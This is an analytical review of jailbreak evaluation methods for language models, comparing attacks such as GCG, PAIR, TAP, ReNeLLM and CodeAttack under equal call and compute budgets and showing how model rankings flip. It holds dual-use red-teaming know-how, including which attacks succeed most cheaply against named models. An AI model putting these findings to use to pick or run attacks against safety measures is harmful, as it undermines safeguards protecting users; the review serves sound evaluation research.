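
On Llama 2, repetition beat every attack except LAA. On the two later models it came close to AutoDAN, but on Llama 3 it fell 38 points short of LAA. So repetition can match most of the elaborate attacks in this comparison, but it does not explain the success of the best one, LAA, on every model. These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the reasoning still applies to any model whose answers vary from one attempt to the next.

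The list of requests also raises all of these rates, because many of Chu and colleagues' requests are questions that a model could reasonably answer, such as how the creators of adult content manage their online presence. Across the eight models, unaltered requests succeeded an average of 83% of the time in the adult-content category and 6% in the hate and harassment category. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such gaps are not evidence that models are more vulnerable in one area than in another, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. The comparison could amount to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in the other.

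They recommend that anyone proposing an attack with many attempts show that it outperforms sampling the same number of responses to the unaltered request. A stronger baseline would alter the request at random each time, as Hughes and colleagues did. Nguyen and colleagues recommend something similar but would also keep the one-attempt baseline. Comparing the one-attempt and many-attempt baselines measures the effect of repetition, and comparing the attack with the many-attempt baseline measures the effect of altering the prompts.

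### Single-trial and many-trial attacks

Beyer and colleagues describe the mismatch between Generation Exploitation and GCG as a general problem in the field. Some attacks, which they call "many-trial", send many prompts and judge every response until one succeeds or the budget runs out. Others, which they call "single-trial", optimise a prompt and test only the finished version. Beyer and colleagues want researchers to distinguish the two clearly and to compare attacks at the same budget or the same success rate, unless one attack beats the others on every measure.

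Which budget to equalise depends on what limits the attacker. A provider can easily spot someone who sends hundreds of nearly identical prompts, so a single carefully optimised prompt is more useful there. Computing time matters more than the number of responses for an attacker who runs an open model on private hardware. Chu and colleagues recorded average running times for their full list of requests of 2,162 minutes for GCG with 500 steps and 341 minutes for Generation Exploitation with 50 responses. If the time grows in proportion to the number of responses, 392 responses would take about 2,700 minutes. The original comparison of 392 responses to one may therefore have been fairly even in computing time. Generation Exploitation could be the better attack for someone with a fixed amount of computing time, even though the 89% and the 31% estimate different things.

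A smaller experiment shows that the choice of response budget can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the open model Vicuna-7B, using the same 50 requests and the same language-model judge. A template attack called DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five responses, DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five independent starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. However, when Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points but the order of the attacks stayed the same.

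Published papers often don't make clear which kind of success rate they report. Chouldechova and colleagues found two incompatible uses of "Top-1" success rate. In one, the evaluator may use a different prompt for each request, and in the other, the evaluator reports the success rate of the single template that works best across all requests. Suppose there are four requests, and one template succeeds only on A and B while another succeeds only on C and D. The rate is 100% under the first definition and 50% under the second. If the evaluator picked the best template based on results from those same requests, the 50% will tend to overstate how well that template would do on new ones.

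Even with identical budgets and definitions, small technical differences can change the result. In the experiment where GCG reached 91% within 250 steps, leaving out a single whitespace marker that should come at the start of Llama 2's answer reduced the success rate to 63%. On Llama 3.1, the rate ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable choices of chat format, numerical precision and character filter. Omitting the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, lowered it to 47%. Short lists of requests also add random error. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%.

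Beyer and colleagues also present arguments against their own position. Small tests let researchers with little computing power try out ideas, and they can still reveal large effects. Other fields have also advanced with flawed measures. Image generation, for example, improved rapidly even though its standard metrics agreed poorly with human perception. These are good reasons to keep running small experiments, but they give little reason to trust a ranking that depends on how many responses each attack had.

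### Success under different criteria

Two rates can also differ in what counts as success. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five of the 76 developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the program they used as a judge.

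Wan and colleagues gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3, all produced with GCG. Hand labelling showed little difference between the models, with success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look more vulnerable, at 4.4% against 1.9%, while OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama 3 look more vulnerable, at 7.7% against 3.5%. The HarmBench difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and only one researcher labelled the responses by hand.

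Most of the hand-labelled Llama 3 successes that the HarmBench classifier missed were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. Some of these misses may reflect a stricter criterion, since the classifier counts only unambiguous instances of the requested behaviour. The moderation tool's disagreements with the hand labels were mostly refusals that it flagged and that mentioned bombs or weapons. A stricter criterion changes the estimand, so the comparison loses its conceptual coherence, whereas flagging a refusal is a measurement error under any sensible criterion.

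### Red teaming without a rate

A red team can reasonably reply that it never set out to measure anything. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and limit their argument to success rates that someone might want to compare. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on experience at Microsoft to defend the distinction between red teaming and measurement. They argue that benchmarks measure kinds of harm that someone has already defined, while a red team also looks for new ones. In one operation, the team connected a jailbroken model to speech software to test whether the combination could run a scam from start to finish. A working demonstration was enough to answer that question, so the team did not need a success rate.

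Collecting 392 responses is acceptable for this purpose. If their judge was mostly right, Huang and colleagues showed that anyone willing to vary the settings and sort through the output could get Llama 2 to comply with most of the unaltered requests on their list. A developer could act on that finding without knowing how GCG would have performed under the same conditions.

The reply covers only the claim that a failure exists. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that a team that has found a harmful response may not know how likely the same prompt, or a similar one, is to produce another. To find out whether an image generator tended towards gender bias, they counted outcomes, sending each prompt 50 times and labelling the people in the pictures.

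A search that finds nothing is even weaker evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the absence of identified risks does not mean the risks are low, because flaws often escape detection, particularly when a red team has limited access or resources. It adds that the results depend on who is on the team, their instructions and the number of attack rounds. If one team finds ten failures in a model and another finds two in its successor, the successor may be safer, or the second team may have searched less thoroughly. To present the lower count as an improvement, a developer has to show that the two searches were equivalent.

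## Comparisons at an equal number of attempts

The simplest way to make two searches equivalent is to allow both the same number of attempts. Fair-ASR, a protocol by He and colleagues, applies this idea, and they used it to compare eleven published attacks. The attacks are comparable at the chosen budget, but a different budget can reverse their ranking. The ranking of two models can also reverse when the evaluator switches to another attack, even if every attack gets the same number of attempts.

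### How Fair-ASR counts

Giving every attack the same budget requires a unit that applies to all of them. Some attacks send ready-made templates, while others use a second language model, the helper, to write and revise the prompts. Both kinds have to query the target model, so He and colleagues count target calls. They also chose this unit because rate limits and account closures restrict how many target calls a real attacker can make, and because anyone can count the calls exactly, whereas outsiders can only estimate how many FLOPs a closed model uses.

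Every response counts against the budget, including refusals and responses that a filter blocks. The warm-up queries that some attacks use to gather experience before the main search also count. Otherwise, an attack could use information about the target from queries that were not counted.

The evaluator stops working on a request at the first response the judge accepts and records the number of that call. One run with a limit of 100 calls then gives both the whole curve of ASR@k and the average number of target calls. The two are related by

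average calls = (1 − ASR@0) + (1 − ASR@1) + … + (1 − ASR@(B − 1))

where B is the limit and ASR@0 is zero. This holds because the evaluator makes the first call on every request, the second only on requests that failed the first, and so on. In the opening example of three requests and five attempts, the terms are 1, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which add up to the 3.3 given there.

A high average number of calls can come from slow successes or from failures. One of the eleven attacks, TAP, is a tree search in which a helper model drafts several versions of a prompt and drops the unpromising ones. On GPT-4o it used an average of 27.5 calls per request, with a limit of 100. The 15% of requests that failed used all 100 calls and so contributed 15 calls to the average, which means the successful ones took about 15 calls each. On OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b the average was 85.7, but most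 of that came from failures, and the successes took about 36 calls each.

The discounted score in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* rests on the idea that each further call gives the provider another chance to detect the attack. A success counts as

1 − 0.2 × (extra calls / limit)²

so that an immediate success scores 1 and one that takes the whole budget scores 0.8. The factor of 0.2 is a choice, and a larger one would penalise slow attacks more. The score also depends on how the researchers run the attack. In their tests, PAIR, an attack in which a helper rewrites the prompt after each response, always ran for its full 20 steps. Its scores on the three target models are exactly four fifths of its success rates (48% instead of 60% on one of them), so the discount shows nothing about how early PAIR could have stopped.

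### Attack rankings at different budgets

The study by He and colleagues covered three sets of handwritten templates, the random alterations of Hughes and colleagues, and seven attacks that use a helper model. The targets were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4o, all at temperature zero. The main comparison used 200 HarmBench requests, a limit of 100 calls, and one judge, the classifier Llama Guard 4. They then repeated the tests with a different helper model and with the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, another public list.

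On the smaller Llama model, the tree search succeeded on 60.5% of requests after five calls, compared with 43.5% for random variation. After 100 calls, random variation succeeded on 96.0% and the tree search on 91.5%. An evaluator with a limit of five calls and one with a limit of 100 would therefore recommend different attacks, even though both gave the two attacks the same number of calls.

The tree search's lead at five calls is much more certain than random variation's lead at 100. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 4.9 points at five calls and 2.4 points at 100. The early gap of 17 points is more than three standard errors, while the late gap of 4.5 points, or nine requests out of 200, is slightly less than two. But random variation finished ahead on this model with both helpers and both lists of requests, by three to five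 points each time. The tree search certainly lost its lead, though random variation may not be better at 100 calls.

He and colleagues checked the stability of their curves by resampling the requests 2,000 times. The curves kept their general shapes, but some attacks' confidence intervals overlapped at particular budgets, and the researchers warn against ranking attacks on small differences. Resampling the requests does not capture the chance variation from rerunning an attack. The study's two sets of results for random variation on the same 200 requests and models, presumably from separate runs, differ by up to 6.5 points.

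The crossing of the curves also appears in the averages over all five models. These are the success rates on the JailbreakBench requests:

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM (helper rewriting combined with templates) | 40.4% | 83.8% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP (tree search) | 16.4% | 36.4% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Random variation | 9.2% | 27.2% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
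| Rainbow Teaming (helper builds a varied archive of prompts) | 2.2% | 24.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| PAIR (rewriting after each response) | 0.8% | 29.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

He and colleagues ranked eight attacks in this way. PAIR came last at one call, third at five and sixth at 100, while ReNeLLM came first at every budget. A single budget is enough to rank two attacks if one's curve lies above the other's throughout, but the evaluator has to see both curves to know that. Nguyen and colleagues likewise recommend reporting success at several budgets where possible.

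The left-hand columns may understate how well some attacks work with few calls. The researchers set up each attack for a search of up to 100 calls and took the five-call success rate from that same run. An attack that uses its first calls to warm up will look weak at five calls, although someone with only five calls would probably configure it differently.

Simple attacks also compared better when every attack had the same number of calls. Over the five models and the 200 HarmBench requests, random variation had an average success rate of 81.3% at 100 calls, higher than six of the seven attacks that use a helper. CodeAttack, a set of eight handwritten templates, averaged 90.7% within eight calls. On the smaller Llama model, a single CodeAttack template succeeded on 62% of requests at the first call, while random variation and PAIR were both still below that rate after ten calls. Such templates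 can become less effective, however. On three newer models, the same eight succeeded on between 11% and 33% of JailbreakBench requests, although a different judge scored those tests.

### Model rankings at the same budget

He and colleagues concentrate on what their results show about attacks. Read across, the same table compares models, and there the choice of attack matters as much as the budget did above. These are the success rates on the HarmBench requests after 100 calls, or eight for the templates:

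| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | 96.0% | 92.0% | 71.0% | 54.5% |
| TAP | 91.5% | 58.0% | 22.5% | 85.0% |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 78.5% |
| CodeAttack | 95.5% | 89.5% | 83.5% | 89.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 98.5% |

Under random variation, GPT-4o looks safer than gpt-oss-120b, with 54.5% of requests succeeding compared with 71.0% for gpt-oss-120b. Under the tree search, GPT-4o looks far less safe, with 85.0% succeeding compared with 22.5%. Both comparisons use the same requests, judge and number of calls. The reversal is too large to be chance. It appears with both helpers and both lists of requests, and the gap is at least 13 points under random variation and at least 36 under the tree search.

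One possible explanation is that the two attacks exploit different weaknesses. A tree search uses the target's responses to identify promising prompts, while random variation ignores them. He and colleagues suggest that the gpt-oss models refuse in such uniform language that another helper-based attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, had little to learn from. Uniform refusals would also hamper the tree search, but nobody has tested this directly.

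Of the eleven attacks, nine succeeded more often on GPT-4o than on gpt-oss-120b, one was practically tied, and only random variation succeeded more often on gpt-oss-120b. The size of the overall gap depends on how the attacks are weighted. A simple average gives 65% for GPT-4o and 39% for gpt-oss-120b, but it mostly reflects helper-based attacks, which are seven of the eleven. If templates, random variation and helper-based attacks each count for a third, the averages are 64% and 51%, and the gap halves.

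An attacker who is free to choose can use the strongest attack instead of an average one. ReNeLLM succeeded on 98.5% of requests against GPT-4o and 97.0% against gpt-oss-120b, so by this measure the two models are about equally vulnerable at 100 calls. However, ReNeLLM needed an average of 3.8 calls on GPT-4o and 7.1 on gpt-oss-120b, and it also needed more calls on gpt-oss-120b in the three other combinations of helper and request list. A developer who wants to know whether a determined attacker will get through can treat the models as equal, but the difference between four calls and seven could be important to a provider that blocks accounts after a few suspicious prompts.

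Newer models change places too. He and colleagues ran four of the attacks against GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a limit of 20 calls. They used the 100 JailbreakBench requests and had GPT-4o judge the responses on a five-point scale, counting only the top score as a success:

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | 7% | 2% | 12% |
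| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| CodeAttack | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |

Each of the three models is the most vulnerable under at least one attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6's position under random variation rests on five requests, which is too few to mean much. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are harder to dismiss, since it was by far the safest of the three under the tree search and by far the most vulnerable under ReNeLLM. An equal number of attempts makes it fair to compare two models under one attack, but to rank models overall, the evaluator also has to say which attacks matter and how much.

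### Thirty attacks on ten models

The same difficulty is easier to see in a larger collection of attacks. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents turn a paper about an attack into working code. They reproduced 30 attacks and ran them all on ten models, using the same testing program, the same list of requests and GPT-4o as the judge. The reproduced success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. This average is small partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The typical difference was 5.7 points, and the rates for individual attacks were up to 16 points below or 20 points above the published ones.

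On GPT-5.1, success rates ranged from 0% to 94% and averaged 29.5%. Six of the 30 attacks, including the tree search, never succeeded. Of the ten models, gpt-oss-120b had the lowest average, at 9%, and half of the attacks on it failed on every request. Yet one attack succeeded on 82% of requests and another on 51%. An evaluator who left out those two would have thought the model nearly unbreakable. Fang and colleagues conclude in their ICML 2026 slides that a model has no single robustness score independent of the attack.

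The averages depend heavily on the collection. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, GPT-4o averages 74.5% and gpt-oss-120b 9%, a gap of about 65 points. In the Fair-ASR results, the gap is about 26 points. GPT-4o is more vulnerable on average in both, but the two studies used different attacks, requests, judges and budgets, any of which could have changed the size of the gap.

Fang and colleagues did not equalise the budgets. They kept each attack's settings from its own paper to reproduce the published results faithfully. The study therefore supports comparisons between models under the same attack better than comparisons between attacks. The slides list selecting attacks under a budget as future work.

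This affects one of its more striking findings, a comparison of two families of attack. Averaged over all ten models, attacks that revise their prompts in light of the target's responses had the highest success rate of any family, at 60%. Attacks that try many independent variations did better than these on GPT-5.1 (51% against 27%) but worse on GPT-4 (45% against 72%). Fang and colleagues infer that feedback helps only when a model's refusals are informative. But the variation family contains just five attacks, and two of them are versions of the same attack, with success rates of 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. The other three average about 24%, slightly below the feedback family. The reversal may therefore be due to one unusually effective attack rather than to a general advantage of trying many variations. The experiments that change only how an attack chooses its next prompt are a better test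 of this.

### Target calls and helper calls

An attack can make fewer calls to the target by doing more work beforehand. He and colleagues therefore also count calls to the helper, but they keep the two totals separate because the two kinds of call are not interchangeable. A helper can run on the attacker's own computer, where no provider limits its use or monitors it for abuse. Combining the totals would require deciding how many helper calls equal one target call, and that number would differ between attackers.

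For each attack, the researchers found the smallest limit on target calls at which the success rate reached a chosen level, along with the average number of helper calls per request at that limit. These are the results for four attacks on the smaller Llama model with the JailbreakBench requests:

| Attack | Target limit for 60% success | Helper calls | Target limit for 90% success | Helper calls |
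|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | not reached | – |

At 60%, each of the four methods is a defensible choice because no other method needs fewer calls to both the target and the helper, so together they form a Pareto frontier. ReNeLLM suits an attacker who can contact the target only once, and PAIR suits one who has to limit calls to the helper. At 90%, the tree search is no longer a defensible choice because ReNeLLM and Rainbow Teaming both need fewer calls of either kind. Rainbow Teaming uses about ten fewer helper calls than ReNeLLM, but it needs a target limit of 82 calls instead of four.

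The columns are not quite comparable, because the target figure is a limit and the helper figure is an average over all requests. Many requests succeed before reaching the limit, so the table exaggerates how many target calls the slower attacks use.

ReNeLLM needs so many helper calls because a separate classifier checks each rewritten prompt before it goes to the target, and a failed check triggers another rewrite. Neither total includes the classifier's calls, so preparing a prompt takes more calls than the table shows.

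The trade-off also varies with the target model. On the smaller Llama model, ReNeLLM and the tree search used a similar number of helper calls to succeed on 60% of requests. On GPT-5, with a limit of 20 target calls, the tree search used 45 helper calls per request and succeeded on 50% of requests, while ReNeLLM used 26 and succeeded on 31%.

### Costs that the count leaves out

He and colleagues acknowledge that counting target calls does not capture the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), the price of access, or the work of writing templates by hand. In their tests, they allowed ordinary models up to 1,024 tokens per response and models that reason before answering up to 3,072. A hundred calls to one target can therefore produce three times as much output as a hundred calls to another, and cost more even at the same price per token.

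Counting tokens can also change which attack looks efficient. *SoK* (2026), a systematic review of jailbreak attacks and defences, measures an attack's overhead by the time it takes and the tokens that the target and any helper consume. In the Fair-ASR results above, PAIR reached 60% with the fewest helper calls. Fang and colleagues plotted success against tokens per request and singled out PAIR as one of two attacks with high token use, while ReNeLLM used far fewer. The two studies used different settings, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but they show that an attack can make few calls and still use many tokens. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar point about their five-response comparison, in which the rewriting attack also made calls to rewrite and evaluate its prompts. Converting everything to FLOPs would include the computation for these calls, but it would treat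 all computation as equivalent.

Human work is harder to count. CodeAttack uses only eight calls per request, but that figure leaves out the work of designing its templates, which presumably included trying others that failed. Eight calls is a fair estimate of the effort for someone who downloads the finished templates, but not for someone who has to write new ones because a developer has trained a model to resist the old ones.

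Fair-ASR also covers only attacks in which each prompt stands alone. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker leads the model towards the harmful request over several messages, and the model sees the whole conversation each time. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested five such attacks on four models, using 159 HarmBench requests. They first gave each attack its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then limited each attack to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per message and no fresh starts.

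On GPT-5, the success rate of the Chain of Attack method fell from 81% to 46% in the second setting, and that of X-Teaming fell from 57% to 32%. Crescendo, which escalates gradually from harmless questions, stayed at about 25%. Success rates fell most for attacks that can backtrack or start again with a new strategy. The second setting restricted retries and restarts as well as the number of exchanges, so these drops do not measure the effect of fewer exchanges alone.

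The tighter limits also changed the ranking of the attacks. Chain of Attack had the highest success rate on GPT-5 with up to 50 exchanges, and Foot-In-The-Door had the highest with ten, at 65%. But these rates came from each attack's own judge, and some judges were much more lenient than others. When Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree on every success, Foot-In-The-Door fell to last place in the ten-exchange comparison, at 8%.

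## Comparisons at equal compute

Two attacks that each make ten attempts can use very different amounts of computation. Counting computation puts the writing, answering and checking of prompts on one scale. Ehghaghi and colleagues built an evaluation on this measure. It shows large differences in the computation attacks use, but it is less reliable for comparing models of different sizes.

### The work factor

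The work factor, a standard measure in cryptography, is the effort needed to break a system. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, cryptographers assume that the adversary knows the design, so security can't depend on keeping it secret. An adversary can in principle break most ciphers by trying every key, so a cipher's security depends on how long that search would take.

A system's work factor is the effort required by the easiest attack that works, since a sensible attacker would choose that one. Evaluators can only measure known attacks, so any measurement gives an upper limit on the work factor. This limit is credible for an established cipher because experts have looked for shortcuts for decades, but it is much less credible for a language model because researchers keep publishing new attacks.

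### Counting the operations

A language model performs about two floating-point operations per parameter for each token it processes. One run therefore costs about

2 × N × L

where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens. A model with eight billion parameters that processes 500 tokens uses 8 trillion operations, or 8 TFLOPs.

Ehghaghi and colleagues add up such runs to calculate how much compute one step of each attack uses. The three attacks are JailBroken, which disguises the request with one of eight ready-made templates, picked at random for each attempt; PAIR, which uses a helper model; and GCG, which uses gradients.

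- template step = 2 × N(target) × L(response) + 2 × N(judge) × L(judge's input)
- PAIR step = template step + 2 × N(helper) × L(helper's text)
- GCG step = template step + 131 × 2 × N(target) × L(request and string)

The researchers count each step as 131 ordinary runs of the model, with 128 for the candidate strings and three for the single gradient calculation. Counting the gradient calculation as two or four runs instead would change the compute per step by about 1% for large models and 5% for the smallest.

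A risk-compute curve plots ASR@k, termed "risk", against the average compute used per request in k steps. The evaluator stops working on a request after its first success. In this report's opening example, request A succeeds on the first attempt, B on the fourth and C never. If each step takes 10 TFLOPs, the curve starts at 33% for 10 TFLOPs. By the fourth step it reaches 67%, at an average of 30 TFLOPs, because the evaluator has made one attempt on A and four each on B and C.

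Two numbers summarise the curve. Compute to 50% risk is the average compute used at the first tested number of steps where at least half the requests have succeeded. It is 30 TFLOPs in the example, and infinite if the attack never reaches 50%. Average efficiency is meant to measure how much risk the attacker gains per unit of compute. The published formula divides the area under the curve by the largest amount of compute used, which gives only the curve's average height, a unitless number between 0 and 1. The reported values are in risk per TFLOP, so the calculation must include a further division by compute that the formula leaves out.

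The study covered ten open models. The researchers ran all three attacks directly on nine of them, with at most ten steps per request and ten random seeds. They used the 200 requests in HarmBench and the 100 in JailbreakBench, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The results below are for HarmBench. JailbreakBench gave nearly the same rankings, although some requests appear in both benchmarks.

Researchers commonly run GCG for 500 steps, so ten steps is a short run. An infinite cost to 50% risk therefore means only that GCG did not reach 50% risk within ten steps.

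### Four training stages of one model

Tulu 3 is a convenient test case because its developers released the model after each stage of training. The base model has had only pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on tasks whose answers a program can check. Each cell gives the compute to 50% risk in TFLOPs, followed by the success rate within ten steps:

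| Stage | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| SFT | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| DPO | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| RLVR | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |

The model was hardest to attack after the first stage of tuning and became easier to attack in the two later stages. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that DPO overfits to preference data with few adversarial examples, and that RLVR's rewards can make careful refusals a lower priority. They did not test either explanation. The finding matters to developers because they normally release the final version.

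The success rates at ten steps already put the four stages in this order under all three attacks. The model has the same number of parameters at every stage, so a step of a given attack takes about the same compute at each. The risk-compute curve is therefore little more than the ASR@k curve with a rescaled horizontal axis, and either curve can show how quickly attacks succeed.

Small differences in compute need the same caution as small differences in success rates. On JailbreakBench, GCG succeeded on 58% of requests after both DPO and RLVR, while the compute to 50% risk was 483 TFLOPs after DPO and 494 after RLVR. Ehghaghi and colleagues call the extra 11 TFLOPs a notably higher barrier, but the margins of error are 24 and 20 TFLOPs. The 50% threshold can also exaggerate differences. Templates reached exactly 50% on the SFT version in ten steps, and a slightly lower success rate would have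 made the compute to 50% risk infinite instead of 52 TFLOPs.

Compute is more informative when the attacks differ. All three attacks broke the base model on every request, but GCG needed 6.4 times as much compute as templates to reach 50% success. By the same figures, ten template steps use at most about 90 TFLOPs, less than two steps of GCG. Every attack was limited to ten steps, so the template and GCG curves overlap only at their ends, and the study does not show how templates would do with the compute of a full GCG run.

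### Does a larger model resist better?

Qwen2.5 is a family of models that the developer tuned in the same way at several sizes. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three of them:

| Parameters | GCG, compute to 50% | GCG, success in ten steps | Templates, compute to 50% | Templates, success in ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
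| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold for GCG and 2.8-fold for templates. The researchers conclude that size protects strongly against attacks that need a lot of compute and hardly at all against those that need little. Ranking the models by success rate again gives the same order, but the contrast between the attacks is much smaller.

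Part of the 20-fold rise in attack compute comes from the target's size rather than its resistance, because each run of a larger model takes more compute. A model 14 times as large should take about 14 times as much compute to attack at equal resistance, so extra steps account for a factor of only 1.4. Between the two larger models, size and attack compute both grew by a factor of 2.3, so size accounts for the whole increase.

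Average efficiency has the same flaw. It fell 19.7-fold for GCG across the three sizes because each step took more compute. The 20-fold rise reflects the same increase, so the fall in efficiency does not independently confirm it.

### The fixed cost of the judge

However, the factor of 1.4 is too low because the judge has eight billion parameters regardless of the target's size. On the smallest model, a template attack needed 8.2 TFLOPs to reach 50% risk. A target that small uses well under half a TFLOP to generate a few hundred tokens, so at least 95% of the reported compute must come from the judge. The judge also adds about 8 TFLOPs to each GCG step, which is a large share of the compute for a small target but a minor share for a large one.

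The published figures allow a rough correction. If the templates reached 50% on the smallest Qwen model in one step, and both GCG and the templates did so on the Tulu base model, the reported totals give the cost of a single step. Assuming similar text lengths across models, dividing the compute to 50% by the cost of a step gives the average number of steps:

| Parameters | GCG, TFLOPs per step | GCG, average steps | Templates, TFLOPs per step | Templates, average steps |
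|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 billion | 27 | 6.4 | 8.5 | 1.6 |
| 7 billion | 53 | 7.6 | 9.1 | 2.5 |

By this estimate, the largest model took about four times as many GCG steps as the smallest, and two and a half times as many template steps. Larger models resisted better, but most of the gain against GCG came between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Size also helps more against GCG than against templates, but the difference is much smaller than the figures of 20 and 2.8 suggest. Each GCG step takes more compute on a larger target, while the compute for a template step barely changes because the judge uses nearly all of it.

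If the judge were not counted, the compute to 50% risk would rise about 60-fold for GCG and 35-fold for templates, since the full effect of size would apply to both. Whether to count the judge depends on the attacker. An automated attack on hundreds of requests needs a second model to check the answers, but someone who can recognise a useful answer does not.

The stated text lengths do not fit the compute totals, so they cannot settle these figures. The paper gives the judge's average input as roughly 2,000 tokens, which would require 32 TFLOPs per verdict, about four times the 8.2 TFLOP total. According to the appendix, the researchers cut each request to 1,000 characters and each response to 1,500 before the judge saw them, so an average of 2,000 tokens is implausible. An input of about 500 tokens would fit the total, and 2,000 characters of English is roughly 500 tokens. The reported lengths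 may therefore be in characters, although the paper describes them as token counts.

### Dividing by the cost of pretraining

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) had already corrected for model size. They mostly studied classifiers, such as spam filters built from language models, and counted an attack as successful if it turned a correct classification into a wrong one. Larger models always took more FLOPs to attack. Larger Pythia models also took more attack steps, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of steps.

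They solved this by dividing an attack's compute by the model's pretraining compute. Pretraining takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Attack compute and pretraining compute both grow in proportion to N, so model size cancels out. This works well for Pythia, whose developers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens, so a given number of attack steps is the same fraction of pretraining compute at every size.

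Measuring attack compute as a fraction of pretraining compute works less well for Qwen2.5. Howe and colleagues estimate that the developer trained the smallest model on 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on 10.5 trillion. The same number of steps would therefore be a 1.7 times smaller fraction of pretraining on the smallest model, which makes that model look easier to attack. Their method reduces the 20-fold rise in the GCG results above to about 2.4-fold. Reporting the number of steps alongside the compute would avoid the problem.

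Howe and colleagues also used compute to compare attackers with defenders. They trained the classifiers on examples of successful attacks and measured how much compute an attacker then needed to reach a 2% success rate. For every Pythia size on the spam task, doubling the compute used for this training less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and the researchers suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack if the trend continued. The classification tasks have unambiguous right answers, so these results are only indirect evidence about refusals.

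### Extra safety training and the cheapest attack

The comparison of Qwen3-4B with a version called Qwen3-4B-SafeRL avoids the problem of size, because the two have the same number of parameters. The second has had additional reinforcement learning for safety. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that its effect depended on the attack. Each cell again gives TFLOPs to 50% risk and the success rate within ten steps:

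| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

The extra training made the model less vulnerable to PAIR and slightly less vulnerable to templates, but much more vulnerable to GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the developers trained the model on adversarial prompts in natural language, whereas GCG produces odd strings of tokens that such training would not cover. That could explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but it doesn't obviously explain why the model became more vulnerable.

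The success rates at ten steps again lead to the same three verdicts. The curves also show that, under PAIR, the ordinary model was safer at low compute and the SafeRL version was safer at higher compute, which a single success rate cannot show. On JailbreakBench, templates succeeded on 83% of requests against the ordinary model and 84% against the SafeRL version, but reaching 50% risk took 24 TFLOPs for the ordinary model and 29 for the SafeRL version. Because the models are the same size, a curve of success against attempts would have shown both effects.

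The idea of a work factor offers a way to choose between the conflicting verdicts. If an attacker can use any of the three methods, only the one that needs the least compute matters. For all nine models that the researchers attacked directly, this was the template attack. By this standard, the extra safety training raised the compute needed to reach 50% from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs, or by 16%, and the weakness to GCG makes no difference. That weakness would matter if the attacker faced a filter that recognised the templates.

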